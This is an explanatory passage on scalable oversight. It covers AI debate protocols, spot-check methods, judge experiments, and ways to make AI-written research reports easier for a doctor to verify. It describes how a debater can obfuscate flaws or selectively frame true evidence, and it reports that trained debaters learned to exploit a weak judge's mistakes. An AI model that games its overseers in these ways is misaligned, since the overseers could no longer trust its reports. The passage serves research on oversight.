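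The guarantee covers a narrower class of problems than the original result, because the complete human-checkable argument has to be short enough for an AI system to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that it often won't be, because a model may reach an answer in a few steps that humans can't follow, and the version for humans can be far longer. In a hypothetical case where the length of the human version is the cube of the model's, 1,000 steps become a billion. The original form of debate was attractive because the debaters had to spell out only the branch in dispute.

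### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate, first described in a 2025 preprint, keeps the branching but changes the debaters' roles. In the current version (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*), Alice, the prover, splits the claim as before. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination, instead of picking a branch. Alice then picks a sub-claim for which she thinks his probability is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this until a human rules on the final statement. Alice gains when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more when the error is larger.

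This removes the advantage of hiding a flaw where neither debater can find it. Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each one a 90% chance of being true and gives no chance to all ten being true. The sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. She therefore earns very little for an argument that would have won the original game.

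The protocol's guarantees differ for true and false claims. If Alice argues for a false claim, Bob can win on average with computing power comparable to hers, however she splits the claim into sub-claims. An honest Alice can always win if she knows the answers to her sub-claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims change the conclusion only slightly (low fractional block sensitivity). An argument is unstable if, for example, its conclusion fails when any one of 100 uncertain findings fails. The protocol can reject a true claim if Alice has no stable argument for it.

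Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer may be unable to find a bug but can guess where bugs are likely and ask for tests. The programmer then has to supply enough tests to show that the code is probably right, even if the reviewer doubts any single test.

The word "comparable" is misleading for wide trees, because the upper bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. Debaters would therefore have to use narrow splits, and would need 14 two-way splits to cover the 10,000 statements in the example.

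The main theorem in an earlier preprint also contained an error, caused by the preprint's definition of stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. That version still guarantees Bob's success only on average over many questions, and his winning strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer protocol that removes both limits for the same class of problems.

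### Early experiments and the hidden text

The theorems describe ideal debaters, so researchers have also tested whether debate helps real judges. Many early experiments used reading comprehension questions about a text that the debaters could see and the judge couldn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly improve accuracy, but that later work found debate helped when the human debaters were strong.

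Kenton and colleagues then ran a much larger test with models as both debaters and judges, covering nine tasks with 128 questions each. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and with a judge who answers alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with answering alone, it clearly helped only when the judge couldn't see the source text, and letting the judge read the text helped more. Results were mixed on mathematics, logic and science questions, where nothing was hidden from the judge.

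These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the strongest debater was Gemini 1.5 Pro. But they raise the still-important question of whether debate helps judges reason or just shows them quotations they couldn't otherwise see. The doctor is somewhere between a judge who can see the sources and one who can't, because the sources are available but the doctor hasn't read them.

### Stronger debaters and weaker model judges

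*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models and hid no information from the judge. A proposer solved a problem, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution. Both then argued their positions, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither debater had to argue against its own conclusion. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

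The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual logic puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that software could check. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

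| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points (95% range) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
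| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

For the three pairs that benefited, debate reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, each of those approvals would have rewarded a wrong answer.

Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, the experiment can't separate their effects.

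Debate also added less when the judge was better at checking solutions alone. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points, because the judge did better under consultancy. When the researchers used the 122B model as the judge too, with the original prompt, the gain fell to 3.3 points.

The result offers little evidence that narrowing a dispute to one statement helps, because the judge saw the whole problem and the whole solution. Removing every speech after the critic's opening position made no measurable difference. For the three pairs that benefited, judges reached the same verdict with and without those speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. A single critique gave the full benefit with less work, so these experiments support critique agents more than the branching debates that the theorems describe.

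### Human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about technologies that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The judges, who weren't experts, chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. They collected 507 human judgments across five experiments.

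| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups with weighted voting, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate produced statistically significant improvements in accuracy for both single judges and groups. Single judges were still wrong about 42% of the time after the debate, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Their percentages fit a sample of about 92 people, which gives a 95% range of roughly 47% to 68% for their accuracy. The experiment shows that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but the judges were far less reliable than the theory requires, although these debates also didn't narrow the dispute to a statement the judge could check.

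In another experiment, people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which wasn't a statistically significant change, though Carro and colleagues present it as a benefit that carried over.

Model judges had less consistent results. Without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate gave model judges no comparable gain in most settings, and adding more of them to a panel didn't significantly help. A developer who replaces human judges with cheaper models can't assume the human results still apply.

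Irving and colleagues proposed training the debaters, which none of these experiments did. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges became more accurate after debaters practised against copies of themselves. Carro and colleagues cite two later studies. In one, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A judge may therefore be less reliable with trained debaters than its accuracy with untrained ones suggests.

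## Whether the debate argument extends to evidence synthesis

In the branching debate, the judge could rule on one statement out of 10,000 because a single false statement was enough to refute Alice's claim. Synthesis claims can usually survive one error. Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a medicine found no added heart risk, and says that 66 of 99 papers support her. Bob picks one of the 66 and shows the doctor that Alice misread it. The remaining 65 are still a majority. If Bob is wrong, the doctor has learned about one paper and still knows little about the other 65.

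Only a weaker version of the argument for checking a single path therefore applies to synthesis. The judge can check just a small random sample of the studies if a few mistakes wouldn't change the conclusion, Alice has listed all the evidence, and everyone agrees how to combine it. In medicine, any of these conditions can fail.

### Checking a majority by sampling

The protocol by Li and colleagues is designed for claims of this kind. In their example, an AI agent called Alice has to defend a modelling assumption it made in a social science project. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most papers in the field support it. For each paper, Alice writes a sub-claim that the paper is correct and supports the assumption, and labels that sub-claim true or false.

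If Bob then shows that Alice's conclusion depends too heavily on a few labels, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a paper at random and the debate continues on that paper alone.

Suppose Alice labels two-thirds of the papers as supporting her. If her conclusion is false, at most half of them really do, so at least one-sixth of all the papers have a false "supports" label. Bob picks only from the two-thirds, so his chance of picking a mislabeled paper is at least

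(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

Bob doesn't need to know which labels are wrong. If each check has a 3/4 chance of missing a false claim, the chance that 11 checks all miss it is (3/4)^11, or about 4%, so 11 checks give him a better than 95% chance of exposing it. He needs the same number of checks for 10,000 papers as for a few hundred.

An unassisted specialist would need about three hours to check 11 papers, at the estimated 17 minutes per claim. The real figure is probably higher, because the specialist has to check that each paper is correct as well as supportive. The student reviewers in the FactReview test spent 96 minutes on a paper without AI, and at that rate 11 papers would take more than 17 hours.

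Now suppose Alice labels only 50 of 99 papers as supporting her. If one of those labels is wrong, she has only 49 and loses her majority. Bob has to check all 50 to be sure of finding the wrong label, or 48 for a 95% chance.

Alice's labels save a lot of work when the margin is wide. Without them, the doctor could sample papers from the field and count how many support the claim, but would need about 90 to tell a two-thirds majority from an even split with a 5% risk of error in each direction. With the labels, the doctor needs only 11, because Alice loses as soon as one label turns out to be wrong.

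That rule can reject a true claim because of an agent's honest mistakes. If 5% of Alice's "supports" labels are wrong by accident, she still has a real two-thirds majority, but 11 checks have a 43% chance of finding a wrong label and causing her claim to be rejected. A more lenient rule would check 30 papers and reject the claim only if more than three are mislabeled. It would accept Alice's true claim about 94% of the time and a false one less than 4% of the time, but it would require nearly three times as many checks. Li and colleagues' guarantee for true claims avoids this problem by assuming that Alice can label every paper correctly. Their results are mathematical, and they report no test on a real literature.

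### How sensitivity sets the number of checks

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, extends the calculation to other aggregation rules, which turn verdicts on sub-claims into a verdict on the main claim. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more. If switching all the verdicts in a set of sub-claims would reverse the main verdict, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition.

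Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong labels would reverse it, so the wrongly labelled sub-claims have a combined weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

Under majority rule, suppose Alice labels a share p of n papers as supportive. For her conclusion to be false, about (p − 1/2)n of those labels must be wrong. Giving each supportive paper a weight of 1 ÷ ((p − 1/2)n) satisfies the condition. There are pn such papers, so the total is

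ρ = p ÷ (p − 1/2)

The formula is accurate when there are many papers. With few papers and a thin margin, the number of wrong labels must be rounded up to a whole number. For a majority of 50 out of 99 papers, that number is one, which gives a ρ of 50.

| Share of papers said to support the claim | ρ | Chance that one check exposes a false claim | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 50% | 5 |
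| 90% | 2.25 | 44% | 6 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 38% | 7 |
| 67% | 4 | 25% | 11 |
| 60% | 6 | 17% | 17 |
| 55% | 11 | 9% | 32 |
| 51% | 51 | 2% | 152 |

The number of checks rises slowly at first as support falls, then very fast. Going from unanimous support to 60% adds 12 checks, while going from 55% to 51% adds 120.

If a conclusion requires every sub-claim to hold, any one of them can reverse it, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ equals the number of sub-claims. For the doctor's invented report, the statement "every claim in this report is right" has a ρ of 200, which corresponds to the one-in-200 chance that a random check had of finding a single decisive error.

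The work required can also depend on which answer Alice gives. If she says that at least one of 40 studies found a higher risk, and labels only one as having found it, the doctor can check that study, and ρ is 1. If she says that none of the 40 did, a single wrong label makes her claim false, and ρ is 40.

The debaters agree on a maximum ρ before they start. Bob calculates ρ for each of Alice's splits, and she loses immediately if it exceeds the maximum. With a maximum of 4, she could defend a two-thirds majority in a large literature but not a majority of 50 to 49.

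### The cost of longer arguments

If the paper that Bob picks is too complicated for the judge to assess in one step, Alice splits the sub-claim about that paper into smaller ones, and Bob picks again. At each level he has at least a 1/ρ chance of staying on a false branch, so after d levels he reaches a false statement with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The number of debates needed therefore grows in proportion to ρ^d.

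With a ρ of 4 and three levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and 191 debates give a 95% chance of exposing it. If each split had 99 sub-claims, the full tree would contain 970,299 statements, so debate would greatly reduce the amount of checking. But in the earlier tree, with four levels and ten branches that must all hold, ρ^d is 10,000, the same as the number of statements, so picking branches at random would not reduce the checking. The judge could check just one statement in that tree only because Bob knew which branch was false.

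Judges need far less time when the debaters have that knowledge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate a judge must read to decide it correctly. For a problem that a circuit of s logic gates can solve, the judge must read at most log s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The much larger figure of ρ^d arises when Bob can't tell where the flaw is, as in an obfuscated argument.

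Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. If every split has sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is wrong at most 5% of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d human judgments. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, the minimum is 58.

The proof gives the checker every advantage, including an honest Bob and a view of the whole tree. It starts from a set of human answers that makes the claim true. Changing the answers to some group of statements would make the claim false, but the checker is unlikely to ask about any statement in that group. It will therefore usually see the same answers in both cases, so it can't reliably tell whether the claim is true.

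Human judgment is a "black box" when the protocol uses a person's answers to questions but no knowledge of how the person reached them. A verdict on one paper then implies nothing about the verdict on the next. Some classical results on interactive proofs avoid such limits by using details of how the computation works. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, because it would be like reading the code that a person runs on.

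A doctor can sometimes do better than the bound because real studies have things in common. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient registry misses half of all heart disease diagnoses has a reason to doubt every study that used it. This kind of inference isn't possible in the proof, which allows any combination of answers.

### Spot-checks without an opponent

Debate needs an honest and capable opponent, which a developer may not have. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar condition to check a single AI system. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a share ε of the human answers it relies on are wrong. A dishonest system has to falsify more than that share to change the result, so the number of random checks needed is proportional to 1/ε.

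In the two-thirds example, ε is about 1/6, and a 95% chance of exposing a false claim takes 17 checks. Bob needed only 11 because he ignored the papers that Alice had labeled as unsupportive. Li and colleagues describe the robustness condition as a special case of their own condition, in which every answer has the same weight. Chen and colleagues' method requires the whole computation to be laid out at the start, whereas Alice can build her tree as the debate proceeds.

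In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, a follow-up by Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), the overseer can save the AI system's state and restore it before each question, so that the system can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. The researchers trained the same kind of six-pixel digit classifier as Irving and colleagues and took a majority vote over many of its guesses, using images they had selected because the vote wasn't close. The overseer needed about 76 checks to limit the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion, for every number of votes tested from 256 to 67 million.

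Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the overseer could have estimated a plain majority by sampling votes, without an AI prover. Sampling is also enough for counting papers, as the comparison of 90 checks with 11 showed. Their protocol is needed for computations that process the answers further, or that use earlier answers to decide what to ask next.

### When studies have different weights

A majority vote counts a study of 200 people the same as a study of 200,000. Meta-analyses usually give more weight to more precise studies. In the invented example below, five studies compare adults who took ADHD medicine with adults who didn't, and each study's weight is proportional to 1 ÷ (standard error)².

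| Study | Adults in each group | Extra heart disease cases per 1,000 users | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | −2 | 2 | 5% |
| B | 5,000 | −1 | 2 | 5% |
| C | 5,000 | −3 | 2 | 5% |
| D | 5,000 | −2 | 2 | 5% |
| E | 80,000 | +3 | 0.5 | 80% |

The weighted average is two extra cases per 1,000 users, with a 95% range of 1.1 to 2.9. Removing one trial, study E, reverses the result to two fewer cases, with a range that stops just short of zero.

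Four of the five studies found fewer cases among users, so counting studies gives the opposite answer to the weighted average. Under majority rule, the claim that the medicine lowers the risk has a ρ of 2, as low as if every study in a large literature supported it. Alice could defend the claim with accurate labels and pass every check. A low ρ shows only that the conclusion is stable under the chosen rule, not that the rule is good.

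The weighted result is easy to check, although it looks fragile. Suppose the doctor drops any study found to be unsound. Dropping the small studies never reverses the result while E remains, so E can have a weight of 1 and the others 0. That makes ρ equal to 1, and Bob should always pick E. With equal weights, one wrong answer in five is enough to reverse the result, so the robustness condition would require the doctor to check all five studies.

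The conclusion then depends on one expert's verdict on study E. The DeepFact specialists caught between 53% and 73% of planted errors, so an expert with a similar detection rate could easily miss a serious flaw. The expert could split the question into parts, such as whether the groups were comparable, whether the diagnoses were accurate and whether the follow-up was long enough. But every answer has to be yes, so each part adds 1 to ρ at that level.

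### Who chooses the rule

The weights in the table assume that all five studies measure the same underlying effect. A statistician might doubt this because study E differs so much from the others. The usual alternative, a random-effects model, allows the true effect to vary between studies and makes the weights more equal. With the DerSimonian-Laird method, a common version, the weight of study E falls from 80% to 26%. The average becomes 0.7 fewer cases per 1,000 users, with a range from 3.8 fewer to 2.4 more.

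The same five studies therefore show a lower risk if the doctor counts them, a higher risk if the analysis assumes they share one true effect, and no clear difference if it assumes the effect varies. Experts could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which method to use.

Li and colleagues require a simple rule that everyone accepts at the start and an easy way to verify that the conclusion follows from the sub-claims. Alice and Bob could debate the rule separately, but that debate would end with a judgment about statistical method, which the doctor couldn't settle by opening a paper.

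AI systems also seem to need the most supervision at the synthesis step. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026) divided evidence reviews into screening, extraction, analysis and synthesis, and compared AI systems with expert standards on each. Performance fell most in interpretive analysis and in synthesis across sources, where expert judgment was still essential. The debate protocols check the inputs to synthesis but take the rule for combining them as given.

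### Shared data and shared mistakes

Several papers can report on the same patients. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against counting papers that analyse the same dataset as independent evidence, and treats independence as more important than the number of citations.

Suppose that 30 of Alice's 66 supportive papers use one patient registry. If the doctor counts the registry once, her majority shrinks from 66 of 99 to 37 of 70. Two wrong labels would now eliminate it, and ρ rises from about 4 to 18.5. The doctor would need to check 29 of the 37 items instead of about 11 papers, even though all of Alice's original labels were correct.

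Studies can also share a flaw that nobody has noticed. Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine studies has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the flaws are independent, the chance that most of the studies are misleading is less than 0.1%. If a single hidden cause affects all nine, that chance is 10%, and adding more studies with the same problem doesn't reduce it. The chance of finding a flaw in any one study is the same in both cases, so checking studies individually can't distinguish the two cases.

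*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post by an independent author, works out this argument for the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate. It calculates that even a small correlation between errors can make any number of studies worth no more than 100 independent ones. Nobody who works on debate had reviewed the post, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected the definition of stability in that version. But the arithmetic is standard and applies to any method that relies on errors cancelling out across many studies.

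The people who check the papers can also be wrong. If an expert notices only 60% of wrong labels, the chance that each check in the two-thirds example exposes a false claim falls from 25% to 15%, and the number of checks needed rises from 11 to 19. This calculation assumes that the expert's misses are independent. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point for debate. If most doctors misread a particular statistic in the same way, they will repeat the error in all 19 checks.

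### Evidence missing from the tree

Alice can also label every paper correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion because her list is incomplete. Suppose she lists 30 papers, 20 of which support her conclusion, and misses 12 that don't. The true count is then 20 of 42, a minority. Omissions on this scale are plausible. McGuire cites a 2026 benchmark in which three language models searched for papers on a given topic and each failed to find over 60% of the relevant ones.

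The protocol assumes the list is complete, because otherwise the conclusion wouldn't follow from the labels. Alice could add the sub-claim "this list is complete", which would raise ρ only from 4 to 5, but checking it would be most of the work. The doctor would have to run a second search or sample the rejected documents, and both methods leave some uncertainty.

As the opponent, Bob can help by running his own search. If he names a relevant paper that Alice left out, the doctor can quickly confirm that it exists and is relevant. But Bob would have to find at least ten unsupportive papers to overturn the majority, and he might well miss the same ones as Alice if he used the same databases.

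Even a complete list with accurate labels leaves Alice some control over what the doctor learns. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater who reaches the correct verdict can still choose which true statements to present and how to frame and order them. Alice might describe the studies of healthy young adults at length and give one line to the studies of patients with existing heart conditions. The doctor could then get the right overall answer but misjudge which patients are at risk.

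### Should anyone assert a fragile conclusion?

Researchers who work on these protocols consider the limit on sensitivity reasonable. Li and colleagues write that "one should be very suspicious of any argument that is highly sensitive" to individual pieces of evidence when each piece depends on imprecise human judgment. Chen and colleagues call an output "not very meaningful" if a few wrong human answers could change it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that their protocol has to reject all unstable arguments because it can't distinguish the correct ones from the false ones.

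The 50 of 99 example supports their view. If each of Alice's labels has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of the papers really support her is slightly under 60%, so she can't confidently say that they do.

She could make a weaker claim, such as "between 40% and 60% of the papers support this". At least ten of her labels would have to be wrong to make that false. The weaker claim's ρ is about 9.4, and 27 checks are enough for a 95% chance of exposing it if it is false, compared with 48 for the majority claim. An agent defending its conclusions under such a protocol would therefore have a reason to report a close result as close.

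The doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe the medicine, and "the evidence is evenly split" isn't enough to decide on, though it may be the most accurate summary available. Some questions remain close because the effect is small and only one trial is large enough to detect it. In the invented meta-analysis, the medicine leads to either two more cases per 1,000 users or two fewer. For a million users, that is a difference of 4,000 cases, so it would be worth a great deal of effort to find out which is right.

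Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation more robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would reduce errors in judging study E if the judges don't all make the same mistake, but it wouldn't supply a second trial of the same size.

How much time a debate can save the doctor on a close question depends on where the uncertainty lies. If it is concentrated in one study, as in the meta-analysis, Bob can point to that study and the doctor can spend all the available time on it. If it is spread across 50 similar papers and any one of them could change the answer, the doctor has to read nearly all of them.

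## Designing reports that are cheap to check

Someone checking ordinary prose with links has to find the evidence, rebuild the argument and search for whatever is missing. An agent could do some of that work while writing the report, when it still has the sources open. In the earlier model of checking time, the doctor's invented report takes 1,800 minutes to check. The table shows which part of that time each report feature could reduce.

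| Feature | Part of the checking cost | Minutes in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotations and links to the passage | Locating evidence, and some of the reading | 200 for locating, 800 for reading |
| A graph of claims and evidence | Tracing dependencies | 300 |
| A log of searches and rejected documents | Looking for omissions | 300 |
| Stated confidence and key claims | The number of claims to check first | Depends on the reader |

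The doctor spends the remaining 200 minutes judging whether the evidence supports each claim. An agent can show the doctor the right passage, but the doctor still has to interpret it.

### Quotations and links to the passage

If a report links only to a 20-page paper, the checker has to find the relevant sentence. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports a survey of 203 peer reviewers in which 88% named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations and 47% said the work took substantial mental effort. A researcher interviewed by Nogueira and colleagues valued Google's NotebookLM because it links the text it generates "to the place in the paper" that the text is based on.

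A program can also search the source for an exact quotation with very little computation. This catches invented quotations, but it can't show that a real one supports the claim. For example, an agent could accurately quote the CHEK2 abstract on common variants of the gene but attach the quotation to a claim about the whole gene. A checker who read the surrounding paragraph would see the problem. Showing paragraphs may be a reasonable compromise, since people in the study by Irons and colleagues were about as accurate with three relevant paragraphs as with the full article.

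*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymGen, a stricter kind of link. When the model writes about a table of data, it writes the name of a cell where it would normally type the value. A program then fills in the value, and a reader who hovers over the number sees which cell it came from.

In a test on summaries of basketball games, more than 99% of the references recorded during writing pointed to the right table cell. When the links were instead made by searching the finished text for values that matched the table, only 35% to 46% were right, probably because the same number appears in many cells. This is a good reason to record the source of a number as the agent writes it, instead of adding the citation afterwards.

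Most sources for a research report are prose, so SymGen doesn't apply to them directly. But the agent could first copy each study's size, length of follow-up and result into a table, then take the report's numbers from that table. The doctor would check the table against the papers once, instead of checking a number every time it appeared. The words around a number could still be wrong, for example if a program correctly inserted "46%" into a sentence that describes an increase as a decrease.

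The choice of supporting passage also affects how easy a report is to check. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people used different kinds of supporting text to check AI answers about documents. They found a tool's selected extracts more useful than passages from a standard retrieval system. One participant complained that a retrieved passage "looks more like a search result than provenance". When the supporting text was inadequate, people often went back to searching by keyword, which a quotation should make unnecessary.

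### How much time readers save

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also timed 60 people as they looked for errors in the basketball summaries. The researchers had put errors in some summaries by replacing a number with a close one. Each person checked two summaries with links and two without, and earned a reward for correct answers. The links cut the average time by 20%. They did not make people better at finding errors, but people felt 5% more confident in their answers when they had them.

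In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a model marks the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them, and the interface colours both. The researchers gave each of 63 students ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with up to two minutes per answer. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones.

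| | Plain answers | Highlighted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers caught | 72% | 55% |

Highlighting saved 15 seconds per answer but made the students much worse at catching mistakes. They also did slightly better at recognizing correct answers, but results varied so much between students that this gain could be due to chance, while the loss on wrong answers probably isn't. If both estimates are right, highlighting improves overall accuracy only when more than about 75% of the answers are correct.

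Most reports would meet that condition, and the rise in overall accuracy would hide the increase in missed errors. Suppose the doctor's report has 20 wrong claims out of 200 and the students' rates apply to it. Highlighting would raise the share of correct verdicts from 78% to 82%, but the doctor would miss nine errors instead of about six.

Newer tools for checking AI agents have had mixed results. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that shows users the evidence for an answer on the web page itself. The extension improved accuracy and cut the time to check correct answers from 82 seconds to 71. But when the evidence was text, as most of it is in a research report, people took 70 seconds with or without the extension.

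Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested HANSEL, a tool that reopens the pages an agent relied on with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. An ordinary link often loses these settings. If an agent limited a database search to adults, for example, a doctor who follows the link might see results for all ages. In a test with 14 people, HANSEL significantly reduced the time they took on tasks they completed correctly. The comparison left out the other tasks, so it doesn't show whether people also reached wrong answers faster.

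Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) used an interface that listed an agent's requirements and assumptions and linked them to its work. They were slightly faster than with a simpler interface but did not judge the results meaningfully better. The new interface increased their confidence most when they accepted a wrong result.

These studies cover short tasks with a single answer. None timed people checking a long research report, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to what the doctor would save.

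### Claims and evidence as a graph

Quotations help readers check one claim at a time. To show how claims depend on each other, Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a graph of the links that prose leaves implicit. Checkers would use it to inspect the argument, while readers would still use the paper to follow the story.

The idea comes from mathematics. Lean is a program that checks formal proofs. A tool called leanblueprint divides a long proof into small statements and shows which depend on which. The mathematician Terence Tao and his collaborators used it to organise a formal proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, so contributors could work on one statement without understanding the whole proof.

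Ma's version has seven types of node, each with its own set of statuses.

| Node | What it records | Statuses |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement the author defends | Draft, stated, supported |
| Evidence | An observation, measurement or citation | Missing, cited, verified |
| Assumption | A statement the author takes as given | Given, questioned |
| Definition | The meaning of a term | Draft, stated |
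| Question | An unresolved point | Open, answered |
| Risk | An objection to a particular claim | Noted, addressed, accepted |
| Synthesis | An argument that needs several nodes together | Draft, stated |

One node can support another, expand on it, contradict it, address it (if it is a risk or a question), or simply relate to it. Authors can change these relations to suit their field.

In an earlier invented example, the doctor's report mentions short follow-up on page two and concludes on page five that long-term use is safe. A blueprint of that argument might look like this:

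| Node | Type and status | Content | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Evidence, verified | Studies lasting under two years found no added heart risk | Supports S1 |
| A1 | Assumption, questioned | The risk doesn't grow with longer use | Supports S1 |
| S1 | Synthesis, stated | No early risk and no later growth together imply no long-term risk | Supports C1 |
| C1 | Claim, stated | Long-term use is safe for the heart | – |
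| R1 | Risk, noted | Newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase | Attached to C1 |

A1 is missing from the prose version, although the conclusion depends on it. E1 and A1 lead to a synthesis node because neither is enough alone. If each had its own "supports" link to C1, the graph would wrongly show them as two separate reasons to believe C1.

A reviewer who knows about the newer studies can add R1 as an objection. The author then has to answer it with another node or revise the argument, and might also lower the status of C1 if it was "supported". The statuses record only the author's current position, because no program can certify a medical conclusion the way Lean certifies a proof. So when the author is an AI agent, the doctor should ask who set the "verified" status on E1.

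Ma's software runs about a dozen automatic checks for faults such as circular support or a "supported" claim with no evidence behind it. If the agent left out A1, the software would warn that S1 has only one supporter. But if the agent linked E1 directly to C1, the software would give no warning, because the claim would have evidence attached. An agent can also hide a weak argument in the text of a synthesis node, or invent a plausible graph as easily as plausible prose. Ma accepts both risks but argues that a graph at least makes each commitment easier to challenge.

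The prototype stores a blueprint as a single file. People edit it as a diagram in a browser, and AI agents edit it through typed commands. Each side's changes reach the other in about 0.2 seconds. Ma tested the prototype with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex and made a blueprint of the paper itself. This shows that the format works as software. Ma didn't measure how long a blueprint takes to write, how much checking time it saves, or whether reviewers who use one find more errors.

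The closest test with people had less encouraging results. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits AI answers and source papers into claims, matches them, and marks claims in the answer that lack support. They asked 26 NASA scientists and engineers to edit AI-written text about four papers on Mars missions, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary source citations.

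PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the AI model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of the model's text as before and found the interface harder to use. More than half mentioned a lack of time, because the researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task and the software was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

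The researchers measured how much text people changed, not whether the changes corrected errors. Correcting one crucial number would barely affect the score. The study therefore doesn't show whether a claim-and-evidence view improves accuracy, but it suggests that a detailed view is of little use to someone who has no time to read it.

### Logs of searches and rejected documents

A checker can sample the documents an agent rejected only if the agent kept a list of them. A useful log would record each search query, the database, the date, every result and the reason for each rejection. The checker would then not need to run a separate search before sampling, and could also notice if the agent never looked in a trial registry.

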